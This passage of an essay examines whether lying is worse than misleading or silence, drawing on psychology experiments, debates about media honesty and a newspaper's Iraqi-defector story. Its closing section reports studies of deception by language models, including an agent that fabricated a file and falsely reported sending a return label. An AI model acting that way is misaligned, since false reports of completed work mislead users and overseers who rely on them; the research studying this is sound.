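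Some arguments for the common view actually support this second ranking. Webber condemns lying because we need reliable sources of information. A campaign that makes the public distrust honest scientists damages the credibility of people who have deceived nobody, which a private lie seldom does. Shiffrin's concern that people be able to learn from one another also counts against destroying records or frightening witnesses. Berstler, however, identifies a wrong that only people who make assertions can commit. This explains what is distinctive about lying but gives no reason to think lying is worse than burning the only copy of a flood survey.

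### How people judge lies, misleading remarks and silence

The second half of the common view, that misleading is worse than silence, has stronger experimental support than the first. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron (1991) described a tennis player who knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version, the player recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it but says nothing because the opponent chooses it himself. Participants often judged the recommendation worse, although the player's intention and the resulting stomach ache were the same.

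Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the study with 313 participants and had different people judge each version. Participants rated the harmful act as more immoral than the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.45 to 0.47). They also thought the act had more to do with the outcome and was more intentional. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) found a similar average effect (*g* = 0.45) when they combined 21 samples on harmful acts and omissions of all kinds. The plausible range was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there was some sign that journals had favoured positive results.

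DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) suspected that people condemn omissions less because omissions leave little evidence that anyone chose them. In their experiments, someone could save a victim, or could press a button that had no effect on the victim but recorded a decision not to help. Participants judged those who pressed it as harshly as those who directly caused a death. If this also applies to deception, people may be lenient towards a silent seller mainly because they can't prove that she meant to hide anything. Their leniency would then be less useful as evidence about morality, since the lack of proof doesn't make her behaviour any better.

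Judgments also depend on whether people imagine themselves speaking or listening. Emma Levine and colleagues (2018) studied well-meant deception in seven experiments with 3,883 participants, including cancer doctors and patients. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave information out than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Levine and colleagues' explanation is that speakers focus more on their own guilt about breaking a rule, while listeners focus more on whether the deception helps or harms them. Saul similarly suspects that a doctor who avoids lying to a dying patient may be looking after his own conscience.

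There is less evidence of a difference between lying and misleading. In a study by Rogers and colleagues, people rated a negotiator's lie only slightly more unethical than a palter, and the difference was not statistically significant. Louisa Reins and Alex Wiegmann found that people sometimes count a deceptive implicature as a lie, so asking them whether lying is worse than misleading may not test the distinction philosophers have in mind.

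These findings can't show whether lying is worse. Saul already accepts that most people think it is, and has an explanation of why they are mistaken. If people saw no difference, Berstler could reply that the harm in the examples had hidden a small difference. People can also be harsh towards someone who has deceived nobody. Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton (2016) found that observers thought worse of people who openly declined to reveal something about themselves than of those who admitted to questionable behaviour. This shows that refusing to answer can damage someone's reputation, not that it is wrong.

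But the findings matter to arguments with factual premises. Herzog's argument depends on people recognising a clearer norm against lying than against misleading. Webber's depends on people still believing the direct answers of someone they have caught misleading them. An experimenter could test Webber's premise by letting participants discover that one partner had lied to them and another had misled them, then letting them bet money on whether each partner's next direct answer was true.

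## Judging a speaker who has said nothing false

A fact-checker who tests each sentence separately will find nothing false in "it was dry all summer" or in Samuel Bronston's answer about his company's account in Zurich. He will catch people who invent facts, but not people who choose true ones to create a false impression.

### Do the media lie?

In December 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in "The Media Very Rarely Lies" that most misinformation is of the second kind. He wrote that news organisations, from the *New York Times* to the conspiracy site Infowars, seldom make facts up. They mislead by emphasising facts that suit their story and ignoring others that contradict it or add context. Readers sent him counterexamples, and he answered eight in "Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying". The following table covers five of those eight.

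| The story | What was true | What readers needed to know, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News: Senator Rand Paul claims statistical fraud in states that Trump lost | Paul did claim this, and Biden's count in Wisconsin did jump suddenly overnight. | Milwaukee, a heavily Democratic city, probably reported all its absentee ballots at once. |
| The Daily Sceptic: a poll finds twice as many vaccine deaths as Covid deaths in US households | 7.9% of respondents reported a vaccine death and 3.5% a Covid death. | The figures imply several million vaccine deaths, which doctors and morgues would have noticed. |
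| Infowars: the FBI says no one died at Sandy Hook | The FBI's crime statistics listed no murders there that year. | The statistics came from local police, but state police investigated the school shooting. |
| Infowars: Obama's birth certificate is a forgery | The file appeared in several layers in Adobe Illustrator. | The software creates layers by guessing which items belong together. |
| Several newspapers, early 2020: flu has killed far more people than the coronavirus | At that point it had. | The coronavirus had barely begun to spread in the United States. |

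Whether the Fox News story counts as a lie depends on how we treat attributed claims. If a report counts as true whenever someone really made the claim it quotes, an outlet can spread any falsehood without lying, so long as it finds someone to say it. Alexander agrees that the Fox story was deceptive and irresponsible. But his claim that the media rarely lie is easier to defend because he doesn't hold them responsible for the truth of what they quote.

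His reply about Sandy Hook is weaker. The headline was false, even if its author had misread the FBI's figures, because the FBI had only left the shooting out of them and had not said that nobody died. Readers also pointed out that Alex Jones, who runs Infowars, had called the bereaved parents actors, and that a jury had ordered him to pay $965 million for defamation. The FBI's figures are no evidence that anyone was acting. But the verdict doesn't show that Jones was lying. A judge had already found him liable by default because he failed to hand over evidence, so the jury decided only how much he owed, not whether he believed what he said.

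Alexander concludes that nobody can remove misinformation mechanically by banning false statements, because someone always has to judge which true facts matter and which studies to trust. His own replies rely on such judgment. He admits that he can't properly explain the vaccine poll or rebut every statistical argument about the election, and that he rejects both mainly because the conspiracies they imply are so improbable.

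In *Why the Media is Honest and Good*, Richard Hanania takes what he calls a more extreme position, that the American press is one of the country's most honest institutions. That claim needs much more support than evidence that the press rarely invents facts. Alexander was the subject of a *New York Times* article in 2021. *More on Slate Star Codex* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who found no false statements in the article but complained that it "constantly insinuates nefarious beliefs and motives" through its choice of words and its omissions. He added that the same techniques could make anything sound shady. This is a useful test, because if a method of writing would make an innocent person look as bad as a guilty one, readers can't use the bad impression to judge whether he is guilty.

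Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Bounded Distrust* that readers can learn from a source they distrust if they know its unwritten rules and what it would suffer for breaking them. For example, if Fox News quotes Senator Paul alleging fraud, a reader who thinks it would not invent a senator's words can be confident that he made the allegation, but learns almost nothing about whether there was any fraud.

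### How widely to use the word "lie"

Alexander had defended a narrow definition of lying before, in "Against Lie Inflation" (2019). He was responding to Jessica Taylor, who had counted unconscious self-serving errors as lies. Alexander objected that everyone is biased about something, so a definition that includes bias would make everyone a liar. He predicted that people would call their opponents liars and excuse the same faults in their friends. He also thought that people sometimes listen when told they may be biased, but defend themselves when called liars.

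Zack Davis, whose model of selective reporting appeared earlier, replied that Taylor had not called everybody a liar, only drawn the line in a different place. He agreed that accusers can abuse a broad definition of lying by proving that someone is biased and then demanding the punishment due to a deliberate liar. But people can also abuse a narrow definition if they treat someone as innocent once they have shown that he didn't consciously lie. At one company, staff told clients that other clients were already using a feature that didn't exist. A colleague who objected suspected that they had persuaded themselves this wasn't lying. Davis usually prefers words like "misleading" and "distorted" where intent is hard to establish, but he worries that people who fear only false accusations of lying will overlook a lot of deception.

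Davis also objected that if a statement is a lie, it is still a lie even if the speaker gets angry at being told so. Alexander replied that people design definitions, much as they design programming languages, and can reasonably reject a design that causes confusion. Both seem right. We can consider the consequences when we choose a definition, but once we have chosen it, whether a statement meets it is a question of fact.

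They also disagree about psychology. Davis suspects that people who say convenient falsehoods usually have no conscious intention to deceive. Alexander points to guilty people who say they are innocent, and thinks deliberate lying is common and important. Neither offers figures. One way to classify a case is to ask what the speaker would have said in private with nothing at stake. Suppose a woman who is twenty minutes away tells a friend she will arrive in ten. If she would have said "twenty" to a stranger who asked, she lied, even if she never stopped to plan it. If she would have said "ten", but would have noticed her mistake as soon as she thought about the traffic, she was fooling herself. If she had made a careful estimate, she was simply wrong. Outsiders can seldom find out what a speaker would have said in private, but internal documents sometimes show it, as the tobacco companies'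 memos did.

Some people define a lie much more broadly, as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This would include omissions, misdirection and even accidents. A colleague who keeps confidently setting himself deadlines and missing them would be a liar by the fifth one, even if he sincerely expected to meet it. An advantage of this definition is that we can check his record without knowing what he was thinking. But a teacher with an outdated textbook also predictably makes her pupils more wrong, and she isn't lying. The definition helps us judge whether to rely on someone, but not what he has done wrong or whether he could have known better.

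### Codes that forbid only literal falsehood

Some people try to stay honest by never saying anything literally false. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this rule, which he calls the wizard's oath, in "Meta-Honesty". He thinks people who check whether every sentence they say is literally true will get better at noticing their own half-truths. He also tries to work out when even unusually honest people may break the rule, such as when a Gestapo officer is at the door.

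In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases*, Davis criticises the rule, pointing out that the question "is this literally true?" is ambiguous. It may mean "is this true as my audience will understand it?", which is hard to answer, or "is there some reading on which this is true?", which is easy to satisfy. Someone who claims that "everybody knows" a disputed fact can say afterwards that he meant most people. Davis can hardly remember when he last told an unambiguous lie, but he thinks that every time people speak, they shape what they say for purposes other than informing their listeners. He fears that someone who obeys the rule but has a strong motive to deceive will become skilled at misleading people in other ways while taking pride in his honesty.

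Davis's main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The State Science Institute issues a statement about Rearden Metal, a new alloy that a railway wants to use. The statement mentions that the metal might suddenly crack after heavy use, that nobody can entirely rule out an unknown molecular reaction, and that further study would be valuable. The Institute's leaders are embarrassed that a private company invented the metal first. Davis imagines the young scientist who drafts the statement. His tests show that the alloy is better than steel in every respect, but he knows his boss wants it to look bad. After each sentence he asks himself whether it is literally true, and it always is.

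The statement contains nothing definite enough to be false, so the railway cannot refute it. A reader who knew the Institute's motive might conclude that the metal must be excellent if this was the worst a hostile laboratory could find. But most readers trust a scientific institute and will assume it has a reason for its warnings.

Davis admits that the rule has some value, because an enemy who can only select damaging truths is less dangerous than one who can also invent damaging falsehoods. He has no better code to offer. A direct question could also expose a young scientist who misleads while obeying the rule, as Webber said of misleaders in general, but newspaper readers usually can't ask him one.

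### What an accuser has to show

The same misleading statement can support very different accusations, depending on what the speaker knew and what others expected of her.

| Accusation | What the accuser has to show | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| She is wrong | The claim is false. | The claim is true. |
| She was careless | People could expect her to check, and a check she could afford would probably have found the truth. | She made a reasonable check, or nobody was relying on her. |
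| She avoided finding out | She suspected the truth and chose not to learn it. | She had no such suspicion. |
| She doesn't care whether it is true | She would have said the same whatever she believed. | She has said inconvenient things when the evidence pointed that way. |
| She misled with the truth | She expected hearers to draw a conclusion she thought false, and meant them to. | She did not foresee the conclusion, or no sensible hearer would draw it. |
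| Her silence was deceptive | She knew the fact, the hearer was entitled to it, and she meant him to conclude otherwise. | She had no duty to tell him, or she forgot. |
| She lied | She asserted something she believed to be false. | She believed it when she said it. |

Dates matter in most of these accusations. If a plumber told the house seller in March that her cellar floods, then she had heard about the floods when she wrote "no history of flooding" in April. But this shows nothing about what she believed in February.

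Anyone who complains of an omission also has to show that the missing fact was material, as investors do in securities cases. An article about a senator who alleges fraud can leave out his age, but if the writer knows of an innocent explanation for the senator's figures, the article has to include it.

How a speaker responds to correction can help distinguish an honest mistake from something worse. Someone who made an honest mistake has no reason to keep it once she understands it, so we expect her to correct it about as prominently as she made it. If she repeats the claim unchanged, she can no longer say nobody told her. This is not conclusive, since she may think her critic is wrong, so her reasons for rejecting the correction are better evidence than the rejection itself.

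### An Iraqi defector in the *New York Times*

In December 2001 the *New York Times* published an interview with Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, an Iraqi defector. He said he had worked on secret facilities for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, including some in private villas and one under a Baghdad hospital. According to the article, American intelligence officials had interviewed him twice and were trying to verify his claims, and government experts thought his information seemed reliable and significant. One of Alexander's readers cited the article as a lie that helped start a war. Alexander replied that al-Haideri really had made the claims and the experts had vouched for him.

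Later reporting suggested that al-Haideri invented his story, either to get an American visa or because Ahmed Chalabi, an opposition politician who wanted the United States to invade, prompted him to. If he did invent it, he lied, since he knew whether he had worked at those sites. The reporting also suggested that American intelligence knew or suspected that the story was invented. Any officials who already disbelieved him in December 2001 and encouraged the newspaper to trust him were deceiving its readers. But nothing in this account suggests that the newspaper disbelieved him, so the account does not support accusing the newspaper of lying or deliberately misleading people.

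Readers were entitled to expect a leading newspaper to test such a serious claim before giving it so much attention, not just to record accurately what a stranger had said in Bangkok. To its credit, the newspaper warned them that officials were still checking the claim, but the experts' endorsement probably made the warning seem less important. Alexander suggests that journalists could have asked whether the government had a reason to lie and whether other defectors told the same story, though he isn't sure that either check would have exposed al-Haideri. If the newspaper could have made these checks and didn't, it was careless.

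In May 2004 the newspaper's editors acknowledged that al-Haideri had apparently fooled them and the administration. By then American officials had taken him back to Iraq and found no evidence of weapons work at the sites he identified. The admission is some evidence that the newspaper did not intend to deceive, but it came more than a year after the invasion.

The evidence therefore supports a charge of carelessness against the newspaper much better than a charge of lying. Carelessness is a serious charge, because so much depended on the story. If a critic insisted that the newspaper had lied, it could correctly reply that it had reported al-Haideri's words accurately.

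### Accusing someone of not seeking the truth

People who can't show that an opponent has lied sometimes accuse him of not seeking the truth. A common objection is that this accusation is too vague to answer. It could mean that he is wrong, careless, deliberately misleading or lying, and each of these calls for a different defence. He can choose the harshest meaning, deny it, and complain that his accuser is the dishonest one. The argument then turns to his character, and nobody returns to the original question. Bystanders who agree with him on that question might have accepted that he misquoted a study, but they have more reason to take his side once the argument is about his character. On this view, it is better to say "you're wrong", "you're misleading people on purpose" or "you're lying", whichever one means.

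This is usually good advice, but sometimes each of a person's errors is forgivable and only the pattern is suspicious. A critic may then want to say that the way the person reaches his conclusions makes all of them unreliable. A politer wording that mentions only the latest error would leave out the most important part of the criticism.

The solution is probably to describe the pattern. "You have cited three studies, dropped each one when I checked it, and kept the same conclusion" is a serious criticism, and the other person can answer it by defending one of the studies or showing that his conclusion did change. Elizabeth Van Nostrand's essay on vegan advocacy similarly linked to particular exchanges, so the people she criticised could dispute her summaries in detail.

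### Coding deception in conversations and in language models

To count deceptions, researchers need rules for these distinctions that different people will apply in the same way. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled 29,480 short clips from films and from games in which some players have secret roles, using six labels: full disclosure, selective withholding, accidental leakage, fabrication, evasion, and denial in response to a challenge. Their system of language models first established the facts, what the speaker knew, what an honest reply would have required, and how the actual reply compared. A reply counts as withholding if it gives part of the requested information but omits a material fact the speaker knows, and as evasion if it gives none of the information.

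To check the labels, two graduate students independently relabelled 100 clips using the same background evidence. They agreed with each other on 83% of the clips and with the dataset on 86%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 and 0.82 respectively. So people can apply such labels fairly consistently when they can learn what the speaker knows from a script or a list of secret roles. Labelling is much harder without that evidence. When Bian and colleagues trained a model to label clips without it, the model's score for recognising evasion rose from 33 to 66 out of 100, but its score for withholding fell from 32 to 26. Listeners can often tell from an answer alone that it is evasive, but not necessarily that it is partial.

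Tests of language models have concentrated on false statements. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide misleading output into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implicature). Of the 50 benchmarks they examined, all test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Researchers testing for omission must specify what the model should have said, and those testing for distortion must judge what a reader would infer. Shi and colleagues' definition of deception is wider than the usual one for people, because it includes any output that systematically produces false beliefs, whether or not the model has any aim.

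In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared what models told users with records of what the models had done. The models carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps under some pressure, such as a faulty tool or a conflicting instruction. In one task, a model had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One model told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the label, and it scored higher than the first for completing the task.

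Zhang and colleagues distinguish falsification, equivocation and concealment. Silence counts as concealment only if the model already knew the missing fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would reasonably give the user a false understanding. The model counts as knowing the result of an action only from its next turn, once it has received that result. A misleading statement doesn't count as deception if the model corrects it before the end, nor does a failure that the model admits. These rules closely resemble the ones for human silence, except that they don't require proof of intent.

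Among the cases that Zhang and colleagues could classify, the rate of deception ranged from 0% of 472 cases for Claude Opus 5 to 25% of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all nine models, they identified the type of deception in 414 cases, of which 343 were falsification, 69 concealment and only 2 equivocation. The models may equivocate more often than this, because the rules check for falsification first and count a report that is both false and evasive only as false. The judge was also a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which voted three times on each case. Agreement between its votes shows that it is consistent, but not that people would reach the same verdicts, and we would expect them to differ most on evasive wording.
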